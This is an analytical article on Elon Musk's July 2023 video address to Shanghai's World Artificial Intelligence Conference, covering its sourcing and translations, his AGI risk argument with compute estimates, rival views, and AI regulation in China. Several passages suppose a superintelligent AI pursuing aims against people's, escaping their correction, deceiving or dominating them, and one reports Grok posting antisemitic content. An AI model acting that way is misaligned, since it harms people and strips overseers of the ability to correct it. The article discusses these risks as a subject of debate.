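# Elon Musk's video address to the 2023 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai

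## The occasion, the speech and the surviving record

On 6 July 2023 Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, addressed the opening ceremony of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai by video. In about eight minutes he talked about robots, self-driving cars, the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the need for some kind of regulatory oversight, and China's talent. He took AGI to mean a computer smarter than all humans at everything. Earlier that year he had signed an open letter calling for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. The conference was a showcase for China's AI industry, and the United States had restricted China's supply of advanced chips the year before.

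### The conference and its guest

Shanghai has held WAIC every year since 2018. *Elon Musk says he has faith in China’s ability to develop AI*, Qu and Cao's South China Morning Post report on the speech, describes the conference as an event that Chinese authorities put on to display Beijing's ambitions in AI. The city government and seven national bodies hosted it in 2023. The national bodies included the state planning commission, the ministries of industry and of science, the internet regulator and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to 常喜 (2023) in *马斯克 中国有很强人工智能 下决定一定能做好*, a digest of reports by the Chinese news outlets The Paper and Cailianshe. Yicai Global (2023) counted more than 400 companies on 50,000 square metres of floor space. The 2026 conference had more than 1,100 companies on over twice the space, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026* (2026).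 *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that President Xi Jinping attended that year's opening.

The 2023 ceremony took place on a Thursday morning at the Shanghai Expo Center. Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and most powerful official, gave a speech, and Mayor Gong Zheng attended. Industry speakers included Ken Hu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, and Hou Yang, the head of Microsoft China, according to *AIGC and robots take spotlight as WAIC 2023 opens in Shanghai* (2023), a Shanghai Daily article reprinted by the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality. Tang Xiao'ou, the founder of the facial-recognition company SenseTime, also spoke. Huawei and SenseTime, both under US sanctions, sponsored the conference. The chipmaker Qualcomm was the only American company that was still a sponsor, whereas Amazon Web Services, IBM and Microsoft had been strategic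 partners in 2019, according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk praises China's AI developments at state-backed conference* (2023).

Qu and Cao call Musk the highest-profile foreign speaker of the ceremony. He had debated AI with Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, at the 2019 conference in Shanghai, and had appeared by video in 2020. Tesla also had a stand in 2023, with a blue Model Y and a prototype of its humanoid robot Optimus. CleanTechnica's *Tesla AI Leadership & Highlights At World AI Conference In China* (2023) includes a company photograph of both. According to a Tegna video caption, this was the robot's first public showing in China. The Shanghai firm Fourier Intelligence launched its own humanoid, the GR-1, at the opening session.

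The hosts had clear reasons to want Musk. Tesla's Shanghai factory, opened in 2019, was the first wholly foreign-owned car factory in China, and in April 2023 the company announced a second plant in the city, for batteries. Musk also visited China from 30 May to 1 June 2023, his first trip there since the pandemic. He met the foreign minister, Qin Gang, in Beijing, and the ministry said afterwards that he opposed "decoupling", the separation of the Chinese and American economies, according to Fox Business' *Musk predicts China’s AI capabilities will be strong, reports say*. He also met Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, the country's sixth-ranking leader. He then went to the Shanghai factory, where about a hundred employees had stayed until midnight to greet him, according to Fortune (2023). Qu and Cao observe that his position on decoupling matched Beijing's and that Chinese media reported it widely.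 In the United States, Vivek Ramaswamy, then a Republican presidential candidate, accused him of "kowtowing" to the Communist Party for market access.

### What Musk talked about

Neither Tesla nor the organisers seem to have published a transcript of the address, in Chinese or in English. In 2020, by contrast, the World Robot Conference's *马斯克:今年搞定L5级自动驾驶基本功能,正组建中国研发团队* (2020) came with a written record of Musk's dialogue. For 2023, even the order of topics has to come from press reports. The fullest Chinese account is *世界人工智能大会上，各路“大咖”展望人工智能未来* (2023), by Zhou Yuan of the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily. After an opening paragraph on cars, it covers computing, robots, cars again, AGI and China, in that order. mashdigi's *Elon Musk once again called for greater regulation of artificial intelligence*, a much shorter summary on a Taiwanese technology site, covers computing, robots, cars and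 regulation in the same sequence. Qu and Cao start with China and end with cars, but news reporters put the most newsworthy points first, so the Wenhui order is probably closer to Musk's.

In that order of topics, Musk began with the explosive growth of machine computing, which he said would make human thought a shrinking share of all the thinking done on Earth. He then said that robots might one day outnumber people and would raise productivity enormously, and that people would have to take care that the change benefited humanity. *Musk Says Tesla's Full Self-Driving Tech Available By Yearend* (neo_english, 2023), a report on the business site TMTPost, adds that he foresaw a "post-scarcity era" in which people could have whatever they wanted. He said Tesla intended its Optimus robot to have only enough intelligence for "boring, repetitive or dangerous tasks" that people would rather avoid.

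Musk then said that Tesla was close to making cars that could drive without human supervision and would probably have them later in 2023, though he admitted that his earlier forecasts had been wrong. A self-driving car would spend far less of the week parked. He also offered to license the technology to other carmakers. Few reports led with this offer, but the Chinese audience, which included many car-industry suppliers and rivals, had reason to notice it.

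Musk distinguished AGI from the limited AI that drives a car. He said AGI was not Tesla's field but deserved attention, and he asked for great care with "very deep intelligence" (a loose phrase for highly capable general AI, unrelated to deep learning) and for "some sort of regulatory oversight". He finished by praising China and predicting that it would have very strong AI capability. According to Qu and Cao, he did not directly mention the American export controls on chips, although Washington was reportedly considering tighter ones that summer.

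### Live or recorded, and on which day

Reporters disagree about the form of the address. Qu and Cao, writing in the Post, describe an "eight-minute video shown at the WAIC". AFP, Yicai Global, TMTPost and Business Insider reported that Musk spoke "via video link", while Shanghai Daily called it an online speech. "Video link" suggests a live connection, but journalists use the phrase loosely for any speaker who appears on a screen. The Post's description is more specific because it gives a running time, and none of these reports mentions a moderator, a question or an exchange with the hall. The address was therefore more likely recorded than live, though this is not certain.

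The speech took place on Thursday, 6 July 2023, local time, but Coinspeaker's *Elon Musk Expresses Concerns Over Artificial Intelligence, Calls for Regulatory Oversight* (2023) dates it to 5 July, and Djuric's *Elon Musk Renews Push for Tighter AI Regulations* gives the day as "Wednesday", which was the 5th. Shanghai is twelve hours ahead of New York in summer, so Thursday morning there is Wednesday evening in New York. The Oman Observer's copy of the AFP story, *Musk predicts Tesla self-driving cars 'later this year'* (2023), is time-stamped 07:07 on 6 July. If that is Muscat time, it was then 11:07 in Shanghai and 23:07 on 5 July in New York.

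### Musk's English and its translations

Musk spoke in English, and several reporters quoted him in English, but not all of their reports are independent. The South China Morning Post has him saying that China will be great at anything it "puts its mind into". *WAIC 2023 gets underway in Shanghai* (He, 2023), from the state newspaper China Daily, has "puts its mind to", as does the report by the American broadcaster CNBC that Newsio (2023) reposted. TMTPost repeats the Post's "into" along with the rest of its sentence, so it presumably copied it. The Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk praises China’s ‘very strong’ AI development at Shanghai conference* (2023) matches CNBC's wording, including a word that CNBC had inserted in square brackets. The few remaining English accounts differ only in small ways. For instance, CNBC has Musk as a "tremendous admirer" of China's talent, while China Daily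 has only "admirer". These accounts are good evidence of what Musk said in the sentences they cover.

A second group of English quotations is much less reliable, because the words seem to have been translated into Chinese and then back into English. The clearest case is Musk's praise of China. CNBC quoted him as admiring "the sheer amount of talent and drive that exists in China". In Wenhui Daily, Zhou translated "talent and drive" accurately as 才华和干劲, and the only real change is that Musk admires these qualities in the Chinese people rather than in the country. But TechNode (2023), an English-language site on Chinese technology, quoted him as saying "I admire the Chinese people's wisdom and determination" and, in a second sentence, that they succeed at whatever they resolve to do well, including AI.

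Neither "wisdom" nor "determination" occurs in the English that CNBC and China Daily transcribed. TechNode credits its own Chinese-language edition, which suggests that one person translated Musk's English into Chinese and another translated it back. The common Chinese word 智慧 covers both cleverness and wisdom, so "talent" could easily have become "wisdom" in translation, though exactly how the word changed is a guess. Business Insider printed the same two sentences and credited Bloomberg, and Fox Business also took part of them from Bloomberg. Two translators working separately would be unlikely to produce identical English, so Bloomberg and TechNode very likely used the same translation.

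The drift changes the compliment. With "the sheer amount of talent and drive", Musk was remarking on quantity, as he had in his previous sentence about the very large number of smart people in China. "Wisdom and determination" is praise for a national character, in a register close to that of official speeches. The first version, which is still warm but sounds like Musk, is better evidence of how far he went to flatter his hosts.

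Other changes affect his arguments more directly. The Post quotes Musk as saying that the number of robots "may, at some point, exceed" the number of humans. In Zhou's Chinese and in 常喜's digest, robots *will* outnumber people. Two weeks later, Wang (2023), in *Automatons, for the people, shine at conference*, quoted Musk in English with the same certainty, as saying that "the number of robots on Earth will surpass the human population". Wang's article appeared in China Daily, which had quoted Musk in natural English in its report of 6 July. Zhou also quotes him as saying that humanity is living through one of its most profound periods of change, while in Huanqiu's *世界人工智能大会(WAIC 2023)开幕 合力打造全球顶尖人工智能盛会* (2023) the present is the single most critical period for human civilisation.

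The warning about AGI was softer in Chinese. In He Qi's English version, Musk warns of "some chance of a negative future" and pleads for everything possible to be done to prevent it. In Zhou's version, such machines "also carry risks", and regulation is meant to ensure that they work together in an orderly way. Compression and hurried interpreting explain most of the difference. It would be premature to attribute it to political caution, because Zhou also omits Musk's admission that his earlier self-driving forecasts had failed, which nobody in China had a reason to hide. The digest from The Paper and Cailianshe includes that admission in full.

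The published accounts also disagree on figures. Zhou reports that an ordinary car is in use for 10 to 12 hours a week and that a fully self-driving one could reach 50 to 60, about five times as much. TMTPost gives 10 to 20 hours rising to 168, "or 24 hours a day". Musk probably mentioned 168 for comparison, as the number of hours in a week, and TMTPost mistook it for his forecast. Zhou's figures also match the fivefold gain he reports, and a car could not be in use for all 168 hours because it would need time to charge.

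### What the headlines led with

Wenhui Daily's editors took their headline from the end of Zhou's article. It quotes Musk's belief that China will have very strong AI capability, and a second line adds that once China decides to do something, it will certainly do it well. The title of 常喜's digest makes a stronger claim by using the present tense: China *has* strong AI. Huanqiu's headline was about the conference and did not mention Musk.

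English-language editors were more divided. Those who ran the AFP story led with cars, as in The Jakarta Post's *Musk predicts Tesla self-driving cars 'later this year'* (2023), and so did TMTPost, a Chinese company writing for foreign readers. Coinspeaker and Djuric led with regulation. The South China Morning Post, the Washington Examiner, Business Insider and Fox Business led with the praise of China, as Wenhui had. But Business Insider noted in its full headline that companies under American sanctions were sponsoring the conference, and the Examiner attributed the remarks in its first sentence to Musk's efforts to "stay in the good graces of China". The same remarks thus served as a foreign endorsement in Shanghai and as evidence of a businessman's dependence in Washington. The call for oversight of AGI, the part of the speech with the broadest implications, made the headline mostly in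 smaller technology and business outlets.

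## Machine computing, limited AI and AGI: the argument about risk

Musk's warning about AGI rested on a short argument, which has to be pieced together from several reports. It has five steps:

1. Machine computing is growing much faster than human computing. This survives only in paraphrase. Li (2023), in *CBN Friday Special丨WAIC 2023 gets underway in Shanghai, spotlighting homegrown AIGC*, has the ratio of machine to biological computing power widening all the time, and Huanqiu has it rising steeply every year.
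2. Human thought therefore makes up a shrinking share of all intelligence. This too is paraphrase, from Li and neo_english.
3. AGI would be "smarter than all humans at everything". Qu and Cao quote these words.
4. The result could be a "very positive future", but there is "some chance of a negative future". Both He Qi's China Daily report and She Xiaochen (2023), in Jiemian's *WAIC 2023*, quote this sentence.
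5. People should therefore be "very careful" in developing AGI, as Qu and Cao quote him, and some authority should oversee it.

The link between steps 3 and 4 is weaker than it looks from the quotation marks. Musk's sentence about the two futures does not mention AGI, and He Qi added "with AI" in brackets. Only neo_english's paraphrase connects the two futures to a superintelligent system. This connection is still the natural reading, given what else Musk said about AGI.

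The argument works without steps 1 and 2. If a system might surpass everyone at everything, even a modest chance that this would end in disaster is a reason for care. Musk's remarks about computing make such a system seem near, but estimating how near would require figures, and none of the reports includes any from him.

### How large is the machine share?

Let M be the operations per second that the world's machines can perform, N the number of people, and b the operations per second of one brain. The machine-to-human computing ratio is

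R = M / (N × b)

and the human share of all computing is 1 / (1 + R). N is about 8.2 billion. The difficult term is b, because neurons do not do arithmetic as chips do. Researchers instead estimate how fast a computer would have to be to perform the brain's tasks. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough. Estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, based on what it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in sufficient detail, seemed plausible to him. He put the chance that the job needs more than 10²¹ at under 10%, and stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus.

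For M there are estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry. It counts AI chips in "H100-equivalents", after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* (2026) puts the world's stock at 20.2 million of these on 31 March 2026. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* uses a conversion of about 10¹⁵ operations per second for each, which makes M about 2 × 10²². With Carlsmith's central figure for the brain,

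R = (2.02 × 10²²) / (8.2 × 10⁹ × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.0025

All the AI chips in the world thus matched about 20 million human brains, fewer than the number of people in Shanghai, and humans still had 99.75% of the combined capacity. Other values of b give very different results. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the stock of chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, which is how fast quarterly additions have grown since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

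| Operations per second of one brain | R in March 2026 | People for each brain's worth of chips | R reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.25 | 4 | late 2027 |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.0025 | 400 | late 2032 |
| 10¹⁷ | 0.000025 | 40,000 | late 2037 |
| 10²¹ | 0.0000000025 | 400 million | late 2047 |

Across Carlsmith's plausible range, R varies by a factor of 10,000, but the crossing date moves by only ten years, because each hundredfold increase in b delays it by about five years. Musk's first premise therefore seems to hold whichever figure is right, because the human population grows by about 1% a year and the stock of chips by well over 100%. His second premise is true as a trend, but it was true in 2023, or even in 2026, only if the brain does relatively little computation.

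The other uncertainties are small by comparison. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a margin of about 1.5 times either way. It also counts 8-bit operations, and an H100 performs about twice as many of these as the conversion above assumes, so R could be nearer 0.005. Musk seems to have meant all digital computing, including phones and laptops, which would raise R further. The dates are less certain because they assume that the boom continues. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, 15 million H100-equivalents would draw more than 10 gigawatts. At that efficiency, one for every person on Earth would need about 5,500 gigawatts, more than the world's average electricity output. On the central estimate, R cannot reach 1 without much more efficient chips.

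### From computing to intelligence, and from intelligence to danger

R measures capacity, while Musk's second premise is about intelligence. M includes idle chips, which contribute nothing to intelligence. Carlsmith's estimate holds only "given the right software", which he says may be very hard to create, and it assumes that the machine has enough memory and can move data fast enough.

In practice the link has been strong. Epoch AI finds that developers have used about five times more computing each year since 2020 to train their leading language models, which have become far more capable over that time. But raw operations are a poor measure of the gain. The cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw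 computing grew 2.6-fold. That capacity also depends on memory and on links between chips. On this evidence, R understates how fast machine ability is rising.

Musk may not think that intelligence rises in proportion to computing. According to WordSpike, a site that summarises interviews, he said in a later interview that ten times the computing only doubles intelligence. If that is accurate, the 400-fold growth in computing needed to bring R to 1 on the central estimate would make machines about six times as intelligent, though it is unclear exactly what that means.

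Musk made a better argument in his 2019 debate with Jack Ma. *Musk, Ma differ on status of computers vs humans* (Boreham and Ding) contains the full text. Musk described progress in AI as solving problems with more and more "degrees of freedom", from draughts to chess to Go, with reality having the most. This argument is about what machines can do, so it doesn't require an estimate of the brain's computing power.

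The argument that greater intelligence would make machines dangerous is the least developed part of the address. In an interview with Axios, Musk supported it by analogy, saying that when humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed those primates into very small habitats. Intelligence made this possible, but humans did it because evolution had led them to want land and food. A machine smarter than everyone would be dangerous if its aims conflicted with people's and they could not correct it, or if it served someone with bad aims. None of the reports shows Musk explaining in Shanghai why either should happen. He claimed only "some chance" of a bad outcome, however, so a critic would have to show that the chance is negligible, which is much harder than showing that disaster is unlikely.

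### A demanding definition of AGI

Most people who use the term AGI mean something weaker than Musk did. Shin (2023), in Fortune China's *马斯克准备开发超级人工智能*, describes it as a machine that can carry out any task a human can, at a human level. Deutsche Welle's *马斯克：xAI将与推特、特斯拉密切合作* (2023) describes it as AI that can solve problems as humans do. Zhang Bo, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, applied an even lower standard at the same conference. According to Wenhui Daily, he said that ChatGPT already had two features of AGI: it behaved like a human in conversation and could handle many tasks in an open domain. He called it a step towards AGI.

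Musk was describing what others call superintelligence, the word neo_english used in paraphrasing him. His wording is ambiguous because "all humans" could mean each person individually or humanity as a whole. In April 2024 he separated the two, saying he expected AI smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025 and AI that exceeded all humans within five years, according to Slashdot's *Musk Predicts AI Will Overtake Human Intelligence Next Year*. In a later interview, he moved the second date to about 2030 or 2031, according to Summify's digest.

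Defining AGI so strictly makes step 4 easier to believe, since people would have little hope of outwitting such a machine. But the warning then does not cover a system that only equals a good professional in most fields, although millions of copies of it could do great harm.

### Which side of the line is Optimus on?

Musk contrasted limited AI with AGI and, according to Neo_english's paraphrase, said full AI would come from hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, of high-performance computers, a detail most reports left out. His distinction thus concerned the amount of computing power as well as the range of abilities. He grouped Optimus with the cars as safe because it was "not meant to have great intelligence".

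The distinction has some merit. A program that can only steer a car cannot design a weapon or deceive an official, however well it steers. But the distinction was also convenient for Musk, since it classed everything Tesla sold or planned to sell as harmless and attributed the danger to companies such as OpenAI and Google. Six days after the speech, he announced an AGI company of his own, xAI. According to Deutsche Welle, he said two days later that xAI might work with Tesla on AI software, which could speed up Tesla's progress on self-driving.

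Other speakers at the ceremony already expected robots to become more general. According to Li, Turing Award winner Yao Qizhi said the next important goal after ChatGPT was robots that teach themselves new skills in different surroundings. Fourier Intelligence's GR-1 robot was meant to talk to people using "ChatGPT-like tools".

Musk's plans for Optimus have since moved well beyond a robot with just enough intelligence for boring jobs, and closer to the line between limited AI and AGI. *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that at an event in July 2025 he presented Grok 4, xAI's new language model, as smarter than "almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously" and repeated his plan to put Grok into Optimus. The day before, Grok had attacked Jews on X and called itself "MechaHitler". In another interview, according to Longport's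 notes, Musk argued that a machine needs a humanoid body to do everything a human can do.

Musk's argument about risk concerned what a machine is able to do, so it applies to a robot with a general model inside it even if the robot's work stays limited. If Tesla carries out the plan, the distinction between limited AI and AGI therefore no longer exempts Optimus from that argument. The evidence is thinner for cars. Cooperation with xAI would not by itself turn a driving system into a general one, and the distinction may well still hold for them.

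The size test has fared no better. Epoch AI lists a single data centre with the computing power of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and another with that of 300,000 by June 2025. According to Epoch AI's page on AI chips, the largest in the world in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to Musk's company SpaceX.

### The objections of LeCun and Ma

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and another Turing Award winner, disagreed with much of this at the same ceremony, in a video conversation with Yu Kai, founder of the chip company Horizon Robotics. According to Li, LeCun said he disliked the term AGI because all intelligence, including human intelligence, is specialised. This objection applies more to the common definition, which treats human ability as general, than to Musk's, which requires only that a machine beat people at everything they do. LeCun also thought language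 models were far from any such thing because they learned from text alone, and so did not understand the physical world and could not plan.

The claim about planning is badly out of date now that companies run language models as agents on long tasks, but LeCun's case for safety does not depend on it. He held that engineers could build in guardrails to stop AI systems from deceiving or dominating people. In another talk, according to Digital Watch's summary, *Steering the future of AI*, he compared this with the way careful engineering and regulation made aircraft safe. If he is right, the ape analogy fails, because the designers choose the machine's aims. Musk's "some chance" still holds to the extent that designers might choose badly or build guardrails that fail.

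According to Huanqiu, LeCun called open source, the release of AI systems for anyone to inspect and modify, the only way to make AI platforms safe, beneficial and useful. His main reasons were that outsiders can find faults in a system they can examine, and that a few companies should not control the assistants through which everyone will one day deal with the digital world. The worry about concentration was reasonable, since five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. One of the five was Meta, whose own strategy relied on open models. But a developer cannot recall an open model once others have copied it, and this drawback becomes more serious as systems become more capable. Someone who expects human-level AI to take "years or decades", as LeCun did at a Hong Kong symposium that HKUST (2023) reported,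 can accept the drawback for now, but it is much harder to accept on Musk's timetable.

Jack Ma gave less technical reasons for his optimism in 2019. He said computers could only be clever, which comes from knowledge, and not smart, which comes from experience. He added that people had invented the computer but no computer had invented a person, and that humans could not even make a mosquito. Musk answered that programs had long since beaten the world's best players at chess and Go, and asked Ma to name something humans still did better. Ma replied only that people would invent even cleverer tools, but he later suggested love, because it follows no logic.

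Ma gave no support for his claim that people cannot make anything smarter than themselves, and Go programs were already a counterexample in one domain. He argued more persuasively that nobody minds a car outrunning a person, so there is no reason to compete with a computer at Go. This comparison is a good response to hurt pride and a fair description of limited AI, but it assumes that the machine remains a tool, which Musk doubted. Ma also trusted people to learn from their mistakes, but they can do so only while they are still in charge.

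In 2019, Musk's own remedy was for people to join the machines through brain implants from his company Neuralink. In his 2023 address he asked for care and oversight instead. The following week he said that a "maximally curious" AI would probably be safe because it would find humanity more interesting than a world without it, according to Fortune. Being interesting offers little protection, however, since researchers also harm laboratory animals that interest them. At the Grok 4 launch in 2025, he said AI would "most likely" be good for humanity and called its progress "a little terrifying". If it turned out badly, Hetzner reports, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

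## Regulatory oversight and China's part in it

Musk asked for oversight in a single clause, saying after a warning about AGI that "it's important to have some sort of regulatory oversight", according to Qu and Cao. The press accounts do not show him naming a regulator, a penalty, a treaty, or a level of ability or computing power at which oversight should begin. His request concerned AGI in particular, but Gizmochina's *Elon Musk commends China’s progress in AI and advocates for AI regulation* (2023) describes it much more broadly, as a call for "increased regulation of artificial intelligence".

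Musk was usually this vague about regulation. That April, Fortune (2023) quoted him as wanting "some kind of, like, regulatory authority or something overseeing A.I. development". He had called for regulation since at least 2017. Pastis (2023) recalls in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon’* that he told American state governors that year that AI was a "fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization".

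Musk gave more detail on 12 July, six days after the address, in a live audio conversation on Twitter with Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, and Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Musk wanted policymakers to spend a few years learning about AI before moving to "oversight, with consultation with industry", according to NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,’ and China* (2023). He also suggested an industry body like the Motion Picture Association, the Hollywood trade group behind American film ratings. Khanna preferred something like the Food and Drug Administration, or a commission of experts, because he thought Congress lacked the knowledge. Gallagher doubted that an agency could keep up, and thought even a sensible law might soon be out of date, according to NTD's *Pro-China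 Elon Musk says CCP concerned about AI risks*.

Musk's own forecast left little time for his plan. In the same conversation he expected "digital superintelligence", his usual name for AI far beyond human ability, within five or six years, or by mid-2028 or mid-2029. If "a few years" of learning meant three, regulators would have had two or three years left to write and enforce rules. Film ratings are also a poor model, because raters judge a finished film before the public sees it, whereas Musk had asked for care in developing AGI. Khanna's proposal is closer to that request, since the FDA also controls the testing of drugs before they go on sale.

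Seal (2023), in *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’*, reports that Musk told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in November 2023 that regulation "will be annoying" but that "having a referee is a good thing". A referee is independent of both teams, so Musk may by then have wanted more than self-regulation.

### What he left out in Shanghai

None of the accounts of the address contains any remark on China's role in overseeing AI. Musk praised the country's talent and predicted that it would be very good at AI, but those remarks concern capability. Gizmochina adds that China could "shape the future of the field", but this is the site's own comment. Some accounts, including TechNode's brief report and Wang's article in China Daily two weeks later, don't mention oversight at all.

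Musk probably did not invite China to help govern AGI. The news reports don't mention him discussing China's role in oversight, and such an invitation from an American businessman would have made an obvious headline, especially with China's internet regulator among the hosts. The evidence that he did not mention American chip export controls is stronger, because Qu and Cao reported the omission. Nobody seems to have published a full recording that would settle either point.

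US export controls on chips bore directly on what Musk said. They were the only measure by which a government was already limiting who could train the most powerful AI systems, although Washington justified them by national security, not the danger of AGI. Qu and Cao report that Washington was also considering limits on American investment in Chinese AI and on China's access to American cloud computing, which would have closed a way around the chip rules. Fox Business noted that Janet Yellen, the US Treasury secretary, was in China that week. Any opinion from Musk on the controls would have annoyed one government or the other, but he left out that his prediction about China's AI depended partly on whether the country could get enough chips.

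### What he said about China before and after

Musk did talk about China and AI regulation that year, but to American audiences:

- On 5 June 2023 he spoke on Twitter with Robert F. Kennedy Jr., then a Democratic presidential candidate. He said he had discussed AI risk with senior leaders in China the week before and understood that "China will be initiating AI regulation in China". He had told them that an overwhelmingly powerful superintelligence developed there would be "a risk to the sovereignty of the Chinese government", according to The Korea Times' *Musk says China detailed plans to regulate AI*, and he thought they "took that concern to heart".
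- On 12 July he told Khanna and Gallagher that China was on "team humanity" and "definitely interested in working in a cooperative international framework", as Butts (2023), in *Elon Musk says China is ‘on team humanity’*, reports. He repeated his warning to the leadership and explained why he thought it had worked: "No government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence."
- On 13 September, in a closed session with US senators, he said again that he had raised the risks of "deep AI" and superintelligence with Chinese officials. The source is an unnamed participant whom Edgerton (2023), in *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword*, quotes.

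Edgerton took "deep AI" to mean deep learning, but Musk more likely meant what he had called "very deep intelligence" in Shanghai. He had just told the senators not to worry about self-driving cars, which also run on deep learning.

Musk is the only source for all of this. The Hindu's *Elon Musk says China will initiate AI regulations* (2023) reports that Tesla released no account of his meetings with officials and that Reuters could not reach any Chinese official for comment. The Korea Times quotes official Chinese statements, but they are about his confidence in the Chinese market.

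### Would self-interest bring China in?

Musk's argument has the merit of relying on the Chinese Communist Party's self-interest rather than its goodwill. He claimed that a superintelligence might be too powerful for any government to control. If so, one built in China would endanger the Party's rule, however loyal its builders were, which gives the Party a reason to restrain such work at home. Musk also claimed that China's leaders had understood this, and concluded that they would accept international rules as well.

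The reasoning for restraint at home seems sound if one accepts the starting point, but it is harder to extend to international rules. Restraint in China would not protect Beijing from a superintelligence built in California. A treaty might, but so might building one first and hoping to control it. The leadership's preference depends on how likely it thinks a loss of control is and whether it could tell if the Americans were cheating. Musk addressed neither point in the published accounts. He did see the same problem from the American side. According to Butts, he thought the biggest obstacle to regulation outside China was the fear that Beijing would stay out and gain an advantage.

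Gallagher thought that even leaders who took the warning seriously would not slow down, and that Xi Jinping would use AI to cement "totalitarian control". He and Musk were partly talking about different things, because surveillance needs only limited AI, and a government can want a great deal of that while fearing AGI. Gallagher's objection is stronger if the most general systems also turn out to be the best for surveillance, because the Party would then have to give up something it wants in order to slow down.

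Gallagher also asked, "In what other international framework have they been a constructive actor?" He gave the example of sharing research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and called the result a "pandemic-level disaster" (The Washington Times, 2023). That description assumes the disputed theory that Covid-19 came from a laboratory. In the reply NTD reported, Musk did not name a framework. He said he was "kind of pro-China" and found its people "really awesome".

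A better answer would have been that rivals make arms-control agreements because they distrust each other, and that they need a way to check compliance. Liang, an expert quoted by Tsinghua University, made a related point when he compared AI with climate change: "You can't solve this problem without China." If Gallagher was right about the Party's character, an agreement would need stricter inspection, but that would not show that an agreement could work without China. The difficult question is how anyone would inspect AI development in a country that distrusts the inspectors, and the reports don't show any of the three men addressing it.

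Musk's business in China is another reason to doubt his testimony about how Chinese leaders reacted, which nobody else has confirmed. The Shanghai factory made more than half of Tesla's cars, according to Gizmochina, and Edgerton reported that Musk admitted in the July conversation to having "some vested interests in China". This does not affect the argument from self-interest, which anyone could make. Musk said he warned Chinese leaders in private that the Party could lose power, but his reported public remarks about it came on Twitter, which China blocks. The reports do not suggest that he raised it with the Shanghai audience, though eight minutes at a trade fair may have been the wrong occasion.

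### What China was regulating in 2023

What Musk reported from Beijing was largely known already. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April, seven weeks before he arrived, and The Korea Times said he was probably referring to them. Rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for deepfakes and similar media, had been in force since January, so China was already regulating AI when Musk described it as "initiating" regulation. His new claim was that China's leaders were worried about superintelligence, but nothing in the generative AI rules supports it.

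Seven government bodies issued the final version on 10 July, effective 15 August, according to TAG Alliances' *China’s new measures on generative AI services* (2023). The regulator's page, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), is timestamped 15:00 on 13 July. That was 3 a.m. in Washington, a few hours after Musk told the congressmen that China was "taking action on the regulatory front".

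AGORA's English text of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) is mostly about content. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out material that incites subversion or separatism. They must also use lawful training data, prevent discrimination and label generated images and video. If a model produces illegal content, the company must stop it, retrain the model and report the matter.

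The April draft would have required a security assessment before any new product went public. The final rules require one only for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", so the requirement depends on how far a service could influence the public, not on how intelligent the system is. Even a modest chatbot needs an assessment if it has a large audience. The rules would not cover the case that worried Musk, in which a laboratory trains a system smarter than all humans and keeps it in the building, because Article 2 exempts research and use that do not involve a public service.

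The rules still have some bearing on dangerous capabilities. Companies must explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors, and officials can suspend a service. If the government became worried about AGI, it could extend these powers to cover it fairly quickly. Article 6 also encourages Chinese participation in writing international rules on generative AI, which modestly supports Musk's report of a cooperative China.

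The rules also partly support Musk's view of the Party's motives. They show that it regulates AI quickly when it sees a threat to its rule, but the threat it saw in 2023 was speech. TAG Alliances judged that the requirements became softer and friendlier to business between April and July, which would be surprising if Musk had just alarmed the leadership.

### From the Shanghai address to the talks of 2026

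Vice minister Wu Zhaohui led China's delegation to the British summit of November 2023, where Musk met Sunak, according to CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development* (2023). Xi had launched a Global AI Governance Initiative the month before. *全球人工智能治理趋势* (2026), by Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes the action plan on AI governance that China presented at WAIC 2025 and the World AI Cooperation Organization it proposed that year. They write that the Chinese programme is largely about giving poorer countries access to AI through open models, training and infrastructure. They also observe that Western governments played down safety in the same period. The United States revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, and both it and Britain renamed their AI safety institutes.

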